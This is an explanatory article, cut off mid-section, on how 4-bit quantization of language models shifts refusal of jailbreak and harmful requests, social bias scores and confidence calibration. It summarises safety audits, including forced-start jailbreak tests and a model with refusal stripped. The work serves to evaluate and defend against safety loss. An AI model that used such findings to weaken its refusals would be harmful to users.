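# Finding and protecting the weights behind refusal, social bias and calibrated confidence when language models are compressed

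## What compression does to a model's weights, and the three behaviours at stake

A large language model predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. What it learns in training is stored in its weights, billions of numbers that it uses in every later calculation. These weights take up a lot of memory. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) measured Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta with about eight billion weights, at 14.96 GiB with 16 bits per weight. Model compression shrinks such files. The most common technique is quantization, which stores each weight as one of a few allowed values, such as one of sixteen at 4 bits. Another is pruning, which sets weights to zero or removes whole parts of the network.

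A build is one compressed copy of a model, made with one method and in one format. A 4-bit build takes up about a quarter of the space of the 16-bit, or full-precision, original. Chat models on phones and laptops are usually 4-bit builds, often made by a third party with a single command. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, points out that people usually check only a build's capability. Yet a build can keep nearly all of its capability and still differ from its original in when it refuses, how it treats social groups, or how well its confidence matches its accuracy. One proposed remedy is to find the weights behind such a behaviour and store them more precisely than the rest.

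### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It first looks up a vector (a list of numbers, often several thousand long) for each token. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, a few dozen in a model of this size. Each layer takes in the vector, computes a correction and adds it back. The running total is called the residual stream. Because layers only add to it, an early layer's contribution stays available to later layers unless another contribution cancels it.

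A layer has two parts, attention and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron, also called the "feed-forward" block). Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. Its query and key matrices determine how much each earlier token counts, its value matrix determines what to take from that token, and its output matrix adds the result to the residual stream. The MLP handles each token separately. It expands the vector into a longer list of numbers, the neurons, passes them through a simple nonlinear function and projects the result back. Each of these matrices is a grid of weights that computes weighted sums of its inputs: y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ. The inputs and outputs are called activations, and they change with every text. *LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) reports that the attention and MLP matrices hold 95% of all parameters in models of 6.7 billion weights and more, so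 a quantizer works mostly on these matrices.

After the last layer, one more matrix turns the residual stream into logits, a raw score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits z into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0 get probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If an error multiplies all three logits by 1.5, the order stays the same but the top token's probability rises to 0.79. A model that always picks the most likely token would write the same text with more confidence.

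### Rounding to sixteen values

Four bits can encode sixteen codes, 0 to 15. A quantizer cuts each matrix into groups of neighbouring weights, typically 32, 64 or 128 of them, and stores a scale s for each group. Many formats also store an offset m. A weight with code q then comes back as

ŵ = s·q + m

In the simplest method, round-to-nearest, m is the smallest weight in the group, s is the difference between the largest and smallest weights divided by 15, and each weight gets the code whose value is closest to it. For a group of four weights, −0.30, −0.07, 0.11 and 0.45, the offset m is −0.30 and the scale s is 0.75/15 = 0.05.

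| Original weight | (w − m)/s | Code | Stored value | Rounding error (stored − original) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | 0.0 | 0 | −0.30 | 0.00 |
| −0.07 | 4.6 | 5 | −0.05 | +0.02 |
| 0.11 | 8.2 | 8 | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.45 | 15.0 | 15 | 0.45 | 0.00 |

Each error in this group is at most half a step, or 0.025. One extra bit roughly halves the step, which cuts the average squared error by a factor of about four under the standard approximation that Kurt gives.

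The effect of rounding on the output depends on the inputs. If the four weights are multiplied by activations of 0.5, 2, 10 and 1, the original group contributes 1.26 to the sum and the rounded group contributes 1.20. The weight with the larger rounding error changes the sum by +0.04, while the one with the smaller error changes it by −0.10 because its activation is much larger.

Weights are scaled in groups because of outliers. If 4.20 replaces 0.45, the step grows to 0.30, and −0.07 and 0.11 both come back as 0.00, with errors of +0.07 and −0.11. With one scale for a whole matrix, a single extreme value would enlarge the step for every other weight in it. Smaller groups limit the effect to fewer weights but take more storage. Kaya's builds with groups of 64 came to 4.50 bits per weight, including scales and offsets, and those with groups of 32 came to 5.00.

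### Four quantizers, and pruning

Better methods than round-to-nearest try to place the errors where they matter least. *GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) rounds a matrix column by column and after each step adjusts the weights not yet rounded to offset the output error so far. *AWQ* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) multiplies the weights applied to large activations by a factor before rounding and divides the activations by the same factor, which shrinks the relative error on those weights. The division can be built into the preceding normalization step, so it doesn't slow the finished model (see the survey *Mixed-Precision Quantization for Language Models*, 2025). LLM.int8() does most of its multiplication in 8 bits but keeps 16 bits for the roughly 0.1% of feature dimensions (positions in the vector) where activations reach extreme values.

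Q4_K_M is a format of llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models on ordinary computers. It packs weights into super-blocks of 256, splits these into smaller groups, and quantizes the groups' scales and minimums as well as the weights. By default it also uses different bit widths for different matrices, though the manual page for Debian's *llama-quantize* lists a switch that turns this off. The format therefore uses more than the nominal 4 bits per weight; Kurt puts it at about 4.5, while the builds Kaya tested came to 5.00.

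Pruning makes a cruder change than quantization. Setting the weight −0.07 to zero produces an error of +0.07, more than three times the error from 4-bit rounding in the first group. Pruning methods therefore focus mainly on choosing weights whose removal has little effect. The two techniques are also related, since GPTQ's way of adjusting the remaining weights comes from Optimal Brain Surgeon, a 1993 pruning method. To protect a weight during pruning, one exempts it from removal instead of keeping it at 16 bits.

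### Refusal, social bias and confidence

Refusal is the most visible of the three behaviours. Developers train chat models to decline requests for help with serious harm, and the usual measure is the harmful-answer rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers. Researchers mostly call it attack success rate, or ASR. To decide what counted as an answer, Kaya had a second model read the request and the full reply and label the reply as complying, partly complying, not complying or incoherent. The first two labels both counted as answers. Because a model that refuses everything scores zero, refusals of harmless requests need to be counted separately.

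Social bias means that a model systematically treats demographic groups differently or favours stereotyped continuations. For example, it might suggest a lower salary when the same CV carries a woman's name, or assign "she" a much higher probability than "he" after a sentence about a nurse. Many tests ask questions that the text doesn't answer, such as which of two people in a story stole something when nothing indicates who did. The correct reply is that there is no way to tell, but a biased model names the person who fits the stereotype.

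That correct reply is an example of abstention, which means answering "I don't know" or declining to choose when the evidence is insufficient. Abstention belongs with the third behaviour, confidence. A model's confidence is the probability it assigns to its answer, or a percentage that it states in words. Confidence calibration is how closely that number matches how often the model is right. For example, about eighty of a hundred answers given at 80% confidence should be correct. The softmax example shows how a model could lose calibration without changing any of its answers. Abstention and refusal can look alike, since both may begin with "I can't", but a model abstains because evidence is missing and refuses because answering would be harmful.

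Quantization researchers use "calibration data" to mean sample text that a quantizer runs through the model to record typical activations. This text, here called quantizer data, is unrelated to calibrated confidence. GPTQ used 128 random passages of 2,048 tokens each from a general web crawl. AWQ used a small sample of pre-training text, from which it needs only the average size of the activations. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study of safety loss under quantization, lists AWQ as a method without such a dataset, but Lin and colleagues' description of AWQ contradicts that.

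### What a quantizer minimises

GPTQ looks for the rounded matrix Ŵ that minimises ‖WX − ŴX‖², where W is the original matrix and X holds the activations recorded on the quantizer data. Written out token by token, the quantity is a plain sum:

Σₜ ‖(W − Ŵ)xₜ‖²

The objective counts the error on every token in the sample equally. Suppose that one token in a thousand comes from a context in which the model is about to refuse. If a rounding lowers the error by one unit on each of the 999 ordinary tokens and raises it by 900 units on the other, the total still falls, so the quantizer selects that rounding. Harmful chat requests followed by a refusal presumably make up far less than a thousandth of crawled web pages. If some pattern of activations occurs only in refusals and the sample contains none, the objective does not limit the error on that pattern. Real refusals share much of their activation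 pattern with ordinary text, and the objective protects them to that extent.

The sum also doesn't measure how an error affects later layers. Kaya cites earlier work that found that refusal depends heavily on the first few tokens of a reply. Suppose the first token of "I can't help with that" has a logit 0.1 higher than the first token of "Sure". An error that shifts the difference by 0.2 towards "Sure" makes it the more likely opening, and the rest of the reply follows from the opening. Such an error would be too small to notice in an average over a few hundred thousand tokens.

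The usual checks average in the same way. The llama.cpp documentation lists perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a reference text, and Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Either can barely change while behaviour shifts. When Kaya applied half the usual rounding error to Llama-3.2-3B, the model's compliance with jailbreak prompts (requests worded to get around refusal) fell by 5.8 points, although likelihood was almost unchanged. Frantar and colleagues themselves wrote in 2022 that the effect of compression on secondary measures, particularly bias, needed thorough study.

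Chen and colleagues blame objectives of this kind for the safety losses they found even with harmless quantizer data. This explanation is plausible, but it cannot account for every case. Both of the main refusal shifts that Kaya reports came from round-to-nearest builds, which use no quantizer data and minimise only the distance from each weight to its stored value. Rounding without regard to a behaviour can evidently be enough to disturb it.

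### Keeping a few weights exact

If a small set of weights carries a behaviour, one could keep those weights at 16 or 8 bits, round the rest to 4, and preserve the behaviour with little extra storage. This approach has worked well for general ability, though the results depend on which weights are kept. When Lin and colleagues rounded OPT-6.7B, an older open model, to 3 bits, its perplexity rose from 10.86 to 23.54 (lower is better). They then kept 1% of the channels at 16 bits, a channel being all the weights that meet the same input. Perplexity fell to 11.39 when they chose the channels by activation size, but only to 22.37 when they chose those with the largest weights, and it was 24.23 when they chose at random. *WINDQuant* (2026) keeps 2–3% of weights at 8 bits in most of its experiments, and ranks weights by their size times activation size.

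Both rankings estimate how much a weight contributes to a layer's output on general text. The alternative considered here is to rank weights by how much they contribute to refusal, fair treatment of groups or calibrated confidence, and to give the highest-ranked weights extra bits. Chen and colleagues have tried this for refusal, keeping the weights they identified as safety-critical at 16 bits and storing the others at 4.

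Arguments for protecting particular weights can easily conflate three claims, although evidence for any one of them is weak evidence for the others. The first is that a weight influences a behaviour, so that changing it makes the model refuse more or less often, for example. The second is that the weight serves only that behaviour, so that changing it does not affect grammar or arithmetic. The third is that rounding the weight causes the damage seen in the compressed model.

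Weights that influence one behaviour often influence others too. When Dettmers and colleagues set the outlier feature dimensions to zero, perplexity rose by 600–1,000%, compared with about 0.1% when they zeroed the same number of random dimensions. A model this damaged would be unlikely to refuse properly either. A test that counted only refusals could therefore identify the weights attached to those dimensions as refusal weights, although the whole model depends on them.

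Influence without damage is just as possible. In the group of four above, 0.45 is the largest weight and may well be the most influential, but its rounding error is zero and storing it at 16 bits would change nothing. To a first approximation, the change in a behaviour is

Δb ≈ Σᵢ gᵢeᵢ

where eᵢ is the rounding error of weight i and gᵢ is how much the behaviour changes per unit of change in that weight. Influence is a matter of gᵢ alone, and damage depends on the product. The products also have signs. In the worked example the two errors contributed +0.04 and −0.10 to the output. Restore −0.07, the weight with the larger rounding error, and the total error grows from −0.06 to −0.10, because the error that partly offset the other one has gone.

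There is some evidence that the effect of rounding errors on refusal depends on the particular errors, not just their size. When Kaya replaced the errors of two builds with shuffled or random ones of the same size, the shifts in refusal averaged close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real errors reversed the sign of the estimated shift, though neither reversed shift was significant by itself. This evidence is limited to refusal in two small models. It also comes from changing the errors in all the quantized matrices together, so it does not show which weights caused the shift.

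Weights can be protected even when several behaviours share them. For example, a weight used for both refusal and arithmetic can stay at 16 bits without harming the arithmetic. But sharing does affect whether a search aimed at one behaviour is worth the trouble. If refusal used the same weights as everything else, a general ranking like AWQ's would already have found them.

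## Measuring how refusal and social bias change after compression

Searching for the weights behind a lost behaviour is of little use until someone has shown that the compressed model lost it. This is hard to show because almost any change to the weights alters a model's replies to some prompts, even when the model refuses just as often as before, and a careless evaluator will mistake those altered replies for damage.

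### Comparing a build with its original

A paired comparison runs the original and compressed models on the same prompts and labels every reply. The shift is the change in the rate of a given label, such as the share of harmful requests answered. Churn is the share of prompts whose label changed in either direction. Kaya, who used this design throughout, gave Llama-3.2-3B 400 jailbreak prompts. The full-precision model answered 180 of them (45.0%) and the 4-bit model answered 139 (34.8%). The full-precision model alone answered 54 prompts, and the 4-bit model alone answered 13. The shift is therefore (13 − 54)/400, or −10.3 points, and churn is (13 + 54)/400, or 16.8%.

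The exact McNemar test checks whether a split like 54 to 13 could be luck. It ignores the 333 prompts whose labels stayed the same. If quantization had no overall effect, each changed label would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The p-value is then the probability of a split at least this uneven in 67 tosses:

p = 2 × Σₖ₌₅₄⁶⁷ C(67, k) / 2⁶⁷ ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻⁷

Pairing also makes the estimate more precise. The 95% interval for this shift is −14.0 to −6.2, a margin of about four points either way. With two separate sets of 400 prompts and the same rates, the margin would have been nearly seven points.

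Kaya also measured how much the labels change when compression barely alters the model, using 8-bit builds, which assign almost exactly the same likelihoods to text as their originals. In a test with 562 harmful requests, the 8-bit builds of three models reproduced only 8%, 35% and 7% of the originals' replies word for word. The judged label changed on 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of prompts, but the rates hardly moved (+0.7, −1.2 and −1.2 points), and all three intervals include zero. Running the same weights twice gave identical text, so the software did not cause the differences. Kaya attributes them to greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most likely token. A tiny error can then change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks early on, and this changes the rest of the reply.

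For Qwen2.5-3B, 9.6% is about 54 changed labels. Roughly 29 prompts went from refused by the original to answered by the build, and 25 went the other way. Someone who looked only at the first group would have found 29 apparently broken refusals in a build with nothing wrong. Such prompts are also a poor starting point for finding refusal weights, since most of them may be near-ties.

The 8-bit build is a limited null because its rounding errors are far smaller than those of a 4-bit build, so it sets only a floor for the noise. At 4 bits, churn in the same test rose to 18.0%, 18.5% and 8.0%. Uncompressed models can disagree with themselves at similar rates. When Kaya let the full-precision models pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, as deployed models usually do, two runs of the same Qwen2.5-3B weights disagreed on 15.1% of prompts, and two runs of Llama-3.2-3B disagreed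 on 18.9%.

### Opposite shifts in two small models

Kaya ran two tests on each of three chat models with three to four billion weights. Kaya fixed the main tests in advance, though in a private repository. In the free-start test, the model writes its entire reply to a jailbreak prompt. The forced-start test measures how easily refusal gives way by having the model continue a reply that has already begun to comply.

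With a forced start, the 4-bit build of Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content on 24.2% of requests, compared with 18.0% for the original, a shift of +6.2 points (interval +2.8 to +9.8). Llama-3.2-3B did not shift at all in this test. With a free start, Llama-3.2-3B shifted by the −10.3 points calculated above, and Qwen2.5-3B's shift of −2.3 points was within noise. Qwen3-4B showed no significant shift in either test.

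On a first set of 200 jailbreak prompts, the 4-bit build of Qwen3-4B answered 10.0 points more often than the original (uncorrected p = 0.00018). On 400 fresh prompts, the difference was only 3.8 points and was not significant after correction for the number of tests. Llama-3.2-3B's shift also shrank on fresh prompts, from −14.5 to −10.3 points, but remained significant. An effect chosen because it looked large will usually look smaller when measured again, so the prompts used to find a shift should not be used to confirm it.

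The Llama-3.2-3B build answered fewer jailbreaks, but it also refused more harmless requests written in the same style (15.2% against 9.5%). Its refusals of plainly worded safe requests hardly changed. The comparison was exploratory, but it suggests that the build became more likely to refuse requests written in that style without getting better at recognising harm.

The measured size of the Qwen2.5-3B shift depends on which labels are used. Kaya labelled 400 pairs of replies by hand across the three models, without knowing which build had written which, and weighted them to represent all 562 prompts. These labels gave a shift of +19.4 points (interval +6.0 to +33.4). The judge model agreed with Kaya on 78–90% of replies, but Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance, was only 0.50 to 0.60. For Qwen2.5-3B, the judge model labelled 21.1% of replies harmful, while Kaya labelled 38.3%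 harmful. Generation stopped at 128 tokens, when many replies had only just begun to comply. Kaya counted these as harmful, while the judge model mostly counted a reply only if the harmful content had appeared. With a second judge model, Llama Guard 3, the shift was +11.0 points. The direction of the shift looks secure, but the estimates of its size differ by a factor of three, and the human estimates come from a single annotator.

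### Shuffled, reversed and scaled errors

Shuffled or random errors of the same size as the real compression errors shifted refusal very little on average. Kaya made six builds for each model, three with the real errors shuffled within their groups and three with Gaussian noise. For Qwen2.5-3B, refusal shifted by an average of +0.4 points across the six builds, compared with +6.2 points in the build with the real, unshuffled errors. For Llama-3.2-3B, the average shift was −1.1 points, compared with −10.3.

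Random errors as large as those from 4-bit compression can easily move refusal by several points in either direction, even when the average shift is near zero. Llama-3.2-3B's six builds with random errors shifted by −7.3, −1.0, −6.0, +6.5, +0.3 and +0.8 points, a standard deviation of about 5, and three of those shifts have intervals that exclude zero. The shift from real compression is less than two standard deviations from the average, but six builds are too few to show how unusual it is. They are evidence against the idea that this model simply becomes more cautious whenever its weights are disturbed, though some doubt remains because all three shuffled builds (the first three listed) moved towards caution, by 4.8 points on average.

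Kaya also scaled the real errors by building models with weights W + aE, where E is the rounding error of matrix W and a is −1 (the reversed errors from earlier), ½, 1 or 2. In that order, the shifts were +3.7, −5.8, −10.3 and −17.8 points for Llama-3.2-3B, and −3.0, +2.7, +6.2 and +10.7 points for Qwen2.5-3B. The shift changes almost linearly with a in both models.

Different quantizers produce different errors, so they change a model's behavior in different ways. The table compares each quantized model with its original. Positive numbers mean the quantized model gave more harmful answers.

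| Build | Bits per weight | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 8.50 | +0.7 | −1.3 |
| 4-bit round-to-nearest | 4.50 | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| AWQ | 4.50 | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | 4.50 | build failed | −5.2 |
| MXFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format | 4.25 | −0.7 | −16.0 |
| Q4_K_M | 5.00 | −1.2 | +2.5 |

Q4_K_M produced no clear shift in either model, since both intervals include zero. Its extra half bit doesn't explain this for Qwen2.5-3B, because a round-to-nearest build with groups of 32 also uses 5.00 bits per weight and shifted that model by +4.1 points. A recipe that keeps certain attention and MLP matrices at 6 bits in about half the layers shifted it by +8.0 points, slightly more than the plain 4-bit build did. This recipe chooses matrices by position, without regard to refusal, so it doesn't test whether protecting the marked weights helps, but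 it does show that extra precision in the wrong places can fail to reduce a shift.

A set of marked weights may therefore suit one quantizer and not another. In the approximation Δb ≈ Σᵢ gᵢeᵢ, the sensitivities gᵢ are properties of the model, while the errors eᵢ vary between builds. The near-linear response along the one line that Kaya tested is consistent with this approximation. Kaya also compared the quantizers' error patterns by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical patterns and 0 for unrelated ones. GPTQ's errors had a similarity of about 0.3 to those of round-to-nearest, and MXFP4's had a similarity of about 0.1. A mask (the record of which weights are marked) that removes the most damaging errors from one build would therefore keep some weights exact that another quantizer rounds harmlessly, and miss others that it damages. A mask based on gᵢ alone ought to transfer better between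 quantizers, but it would use storage on influential weights whose errors do no harm.

### Refusal losses behind good quality scores

Kaya's shifts are small compared with those in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026). Kadadekar tested the common shortcut of skipping safety tests if the quality of a build's ordinary answers has held up. The study covers 51 combinations of model and format, from six models of up to about seven billion weights. They include llama.cpp files at seven sizes, five AWQ builds and six GPTQ builds. Kadadekar called a build a "hidden danger" if quality fell by no more than two points, or rose, while refusal fell by at least ten points.

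Seven of the eleven AWQ and GPTQ builds met that definition, with refusal losses of 12 to 68 points. The largest loss was in a GPTQ build of Llama-3.2-1B, but its BERTScore (a measure of how closely an answer matches a reference text) rose by 8.5, so a team that tested only quality would have approved it. Two of the other four builds, both made from Qwen2.5-1.5B, lost both refusal and quality, so a quality check would have caught them.

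Kadadekar also correlated each quality measure with each safety measure within each model. In all 36 pairings, the correlation was positive for some models and negative for others. Unrelated measures would also give mixed signs in nearly every pairing, because if each sign were a coin toss, all six models would agree only about 3% of the time. The result supports the practical point that quality does not reliably predict refusal, but it does not show that the two move in opposite directions in any particular model.

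Losses of 50 or 60 points are far larger than noise. A shift can't be larger than churn, so a 68-point loss means that at least 68% of the labels changed, several times the churn in Kaya's builds. But rounding may not have caused all of it. The llama.cpp builds ran in one program and the AWQ and GPTQ builds in two others. Rounding weights to 4 bits seldom makes a model write better, but BERTScore rose by more than eight points in both the AWQ and the GPTQ build of Llama-3.2-1B. A difference in how the programs formatted the prompts could affect both quality and refusal. Kaya guarded against this by comparing each llama.cpp build with a full-precision copy run in llama.cpp.

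Both studies tested Llama-3.2-3B, but their results for AWQ and GPTQ conflict. Kadadekar reports refusal losses of 23 points for AWQ and 21 for GPTQ. Kaya found no shift with AWQ and slightly more refusal with GPTQ, but used jailbreak prompts and different implementations of both methods. The studies agree on Q4_K_M, which changed judged refusal by at most 2.73 points across Kadadekar's six models, although one of the six builds still failed the study's wider safety checks.

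Ten builds in all were hidden or near-hidden dangers, and Kadadekar looked for a way to spot them with less effort. Builds that lost refusal also tended to lose stock refusal phrases and open their replies in more varied ways. A score built from four such features flagged all ten and left 23 of the 45 compressed builds in a low-risk group. However, Kadadekar chose the features and cutoffs using the same builds, and warns against using them elsewhere without recalibration.

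### Why audits of refusal disagree

Chen and colleagues concluded that every quantization technique they tested weakened safety. Kaya found one model that refused more and one that refused less. Some of this conflict disappears once the model and the quantizer are considered together. Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) did this with two models and four quantizers in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*. Testing only one of the models would have led to the wrong choice of method for the other. At 4 bits, QUIK, which leaves selected parts of the weights unquantized, kept Llama-3.1-8B at 93.3% safe replies, against 93.1% at full precision, while AWQ lowered the figure to 89.5%. The order reversed in Mistral-7B, where AWQ gave 83.1%, close to the original's 84.8%, and QUIK gave 76.4%.

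The measured loss also depends on the prompts. Compressing Llama-3.1-8B with AWQ lowered its score by only 0.6 points on XSafety, an older collection of prompts, but by 3.6 points on OpenSafetyMini, for which Kharinaev and colleagues kept only the questions that a model was likely to decline. Easy prompts make the average change smaller because the original and compressed models handle them the same way. The format of the test can also hide a loss. Llama-3.1-8B and a copy from which researchers had removed the tendency to refuse both scored 73.9% on SafetyBench, which uses multiple-choice questions about safe behaviour. On OpenSafetyMini, the copy's share of safe replies was 30 points lower than the original's, so recognising a safe answer and declining a harmful request are evidently different abilities.

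Models respond differently to compression even with the same quantizer and prompts. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks*, Twagirayezu and Mitra (2026) applied GPTQ to five models of seven to eight billion weights and sent each model 450 harmful medical requests. At 4 bits, Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate rose slightly, while Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 37.3% to 30.7%, even though Qwen2.5-7B was among the models that kept their medical knowledge best. Twagirayezu and Mitra report this 6.6-point drop as a 17.8% loss because they divide by the starting rate. Their largest relative loss, 28.3% for Meditron-7B, is 2.9 points because that model refused only 10.2% of requests before compression. Some of the apparent conflict between audits comes from mixing relative changes with percentage points. The study also identified refusals by keywords, which can be very inaccurate. In one of Kadadekar's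 builds, keyword matching and a judge model gave refusal rates 65 points apart.

Refusal scores can be misleading when a compressed model no longer writes coherently. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) reports that a 4-bit build of Qwen3-1.7B seemed to answer 77.6% of inappropriate requests, up from 56.7%. But 42% of its replies were largely repetition, compared with 3% for the original. When asked for an insult, it repeated half-sentences about insinuation. A judge that has to choose between "refused" and "answered" has no good label for such a reply, so the 21-point rise is weak evidence of a change in refusal. The larger Qwen3-4B stayed coherent, and its harmful-answer rate rose by 4.3 points with plain 4-bit rounding and fell by 3.7 points with AWQ.

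Few of these audits report a paired test. Except for Kaya's, which is paired, the margins below are rough estimates calculated from the published rates and prompt counts, treating the original model and the compressed build as separate samples. Positive shifts mean more unsafe or harmful answers.

| Study | Model and 4-bit build | Prompts | Shift (points) | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaya | Llama-3.2-3B, round-to-nearest | 400 | −10.3 | ±3.9 |
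| Kharinaev and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, AWQ | 1,067 | +3.6 | ±2.4 |
| Kharinaev and colleagues | Mistral-7B, QUIK | 1,067 | +8.4 | ±3.3 |
| Kharinaev and colleagues | Mistral-7B, AWQ | 1,067 | +1.7 | ±3.1 |
| Twagirayezu and Mitra | Qwen2.5-7B, GPTQ | 450 | +6.6 | ±6.2 |
| Twagirayezu and Mitra | Meditron-7B, GPTQ | 450 | +2.9 | ±3.7 |
| Agnihotri and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, plain 4-bit | 300 | +4.3 | ±6.0 |
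| Agnihotri and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, AWQ | 300 | −3.7 | ±5.3 |

Half of these shifts could be noise, and Qwen2.5-7B's is barely larger than its margin of error. Even the clear shifts go in both directions, as one would expect if refusal depends on the particular rounding error. No one can therefore predict from an audit whether a new build will have a shift worth repairing. The 8-bit results are less concerning. Twagirayezu and Mitra judged their 8-bit builds safe, and none of Kaya's shifted significantly after correction.

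### How bias tests produce a score

StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs measure a model's preferences between sentences. StereoSet pairs a sentence that fits a stereotype with one that contradicts it. Its stereotype score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns the stereotyped sentence a higher probability, so 50 means no overall preference. CrowS-Pairs is similar, but its paired sentences differ only in the words naming the group, and it compares the probabilities the model assigns to the words they share.

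BBQ looks at answers instead. Its ambiguous questions are of the kind described earlier, about two people in a story, where the correct response is to abstain. The standard score for these questions is

(1 − accuracy) × (2 × S/(S + C) − 1)

where S is the number of answers that name the stereotyped person and C the number that name the other one. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and correctly abstains on 900. Of its 100 wrong answers, 70 fit the stereotype and 30 go against it. The score is 0.1 × (2 × 0.7 − 1) = 0.04, usually written as 4. It is simply the surplus of stereotyped answers, 40, divided by all 1,000 questions.

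The score therefore depends strongly on how often the model abstains. If a build abstains on only 800 questions and names the stereotyped person in 140 of the other 200, its preference is still 70 to 30, but its score doubles to 8. A higher BBQ score after compression can mean that the model favors the stereotyped person more strongly when it answers, or that it abstains less often.

### Which bias changes exceed noise

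In *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2025) tested four models, each in seven quantized versions. Two were ordinary chat models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, and two were trained to reason before answering. They quantized the models with AWQ, GPTQ and SmoothQuant, the last of which rounds activations as well as weights. They judged significance with a permutation test, which repeatedly swaps answers between the original and quantized models at random and counts how often the gap is at least as large as the real one.

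Preferences between sentences hardly changed at 4 bits. On RedditBias, which uses sentence pairs like StereoSet's, none of the eight 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ builds shifted significantly. With harsher compression, the scores moved towards 50. Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 73.4 to 66.7 with 3-bit AWQ. The lower score may not reflect less bias, because Marcuzzi and colleagues found that quantization made both kinds of sentence less likely. They conclude that the models had become less certain in general. If errors blur the likelihoods, more of the comparisons are decided by chance, which moves the score towards 50.

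In written answers to BBQ's ambiguous questions, by contrast, at least twelve of the 28 builds shifted significantly, eleven of them towards stereotypes. Chance alone would produce one or two significant shifts. The clearest case is Llama-3.1-8B, whose bias score rose from 3.8 to 7.0 with 4-bit AWQ, while its accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, did not fall. At 3 bits the bias score reached 13.0, but MMLU accuracy dropped by 20.5 points, so the damage went well beyond bias. On questions where the text did reveal the answer, most shifts were below one point.

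Kaya found no detectable change in refusal at 8 bits, but Marcuzzi and colleagues found that bias on BBQ rose significantly in 8-bit versions of Llama-3.1-8B, by 1.9 points with AWQ and 2.1 with GPTQ. At 4 bits, it rose by 3.2 and 2.5 points, so GPTQ was only 0.4 points worse at 4 bits than at 8. They did not test whether the 4-bit and 8-bit builds differed from each other. With 13,800 BBQ prompts, even small shifts become significant, including any caused by the software or the way answers are extracted. They also removed empty answers and refusals before scoring, and quantized models left more questions unanswered, so the original and quantized models were not always scored on the same questions. The increase in Llama-3.1-8B is probably real, but these results don't show that 4-bit rounding caused all of it.

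Smaller tests provide only weak evidence. One uses 200 prompts that ask a model to predict people's incomes, and compares how often men and women get the favourable answer. For Llama-3.1-8B the gap was 6.1 points at full precision, 0.6 with 8-bit AWQ, 13.8 with 8-bit GPTQ and below 0.5 in both 4-bit builds. Both 8-bit changes were marked as significant, but nothing about 8-bit rounding suggests such swings in opposite directions, and a few changed answers would be enough to cause them. Another test uses 140 prompts that ask the model to choose a person from one group for some benefit, but let it decline. All four models took the neutral option less often as compression became harsher, which fits the suspicion that part of the damage on BBQ comes from models abstaining less often.

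Later audits don't settle how large the effect is. Agnihotri and colleagues report that BBQ accuracy in Qwen3-4B fell from 42% to 39% at 4 bits, but a drop that size is well within noise on 300 questions, and accuracy alone doesn't show whether the errors followed stereotypes. *QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) compared short-form tests with open-ended writing. Quantized models still refused harmful requests and picked the unbiased multiple-choice option, but their free text showed bias that those tests missed. Ferrara considers this gap robust. It is less certain whether the bias in free text grows with compression, because the result depends on which judge scores the text.

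## Measuring how confidence and abstention change after compression

There are three ways to measure how sure a model is: token probability, stated confidence and abstention, which compression seemed to reduce on BBQ. Compression can change one of these without changing the others, so a study that measures only one can miss a change.

### Three readings of confidence

When the answer is a single token, such as the letter B in a multiple-choice test, token probability is the softmax probability of that token. For longer answers, *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so that an answer doesn't look doubtful merely because it is long. A three-token answer with token probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 gets a confidence of (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5)^(1/3), or 0.71.

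Researchers can measure a model's stated confidence by asking it for a number from 0 to 100 after its answer, or by having a second model rate how much doubt words like "probably" convey. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022) distinguished stated confidence from token probability. The model predicts the digits in "Confidence: 85" after the answer, using partly different activations, so rounding errors can make it write 95 instead of 85 without changing how probable its answer was.

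A model either abstains or answers, so a small error in its probabilities can reverse the choice when the options are close. Suppose a model assigns 0.40 to "unknown" and 0.39 to one of the people in a story. An error that moves 0.02 of probability from "unknown" to that person reverses the choice, though it would not if "unknown" had started at 0.90. A program can also abstain on a model's behalf by withholding every answer whose confidence, measured directly by token probability, falls below a threshold.

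### Three measures and ten answers

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m and n is the total. Adaptive calibration error is similar but sets the bins so that each holds the same number of answers. The Brier score is the average of (c − y)², where c is the confidence in an answer and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower values are better for both measures.

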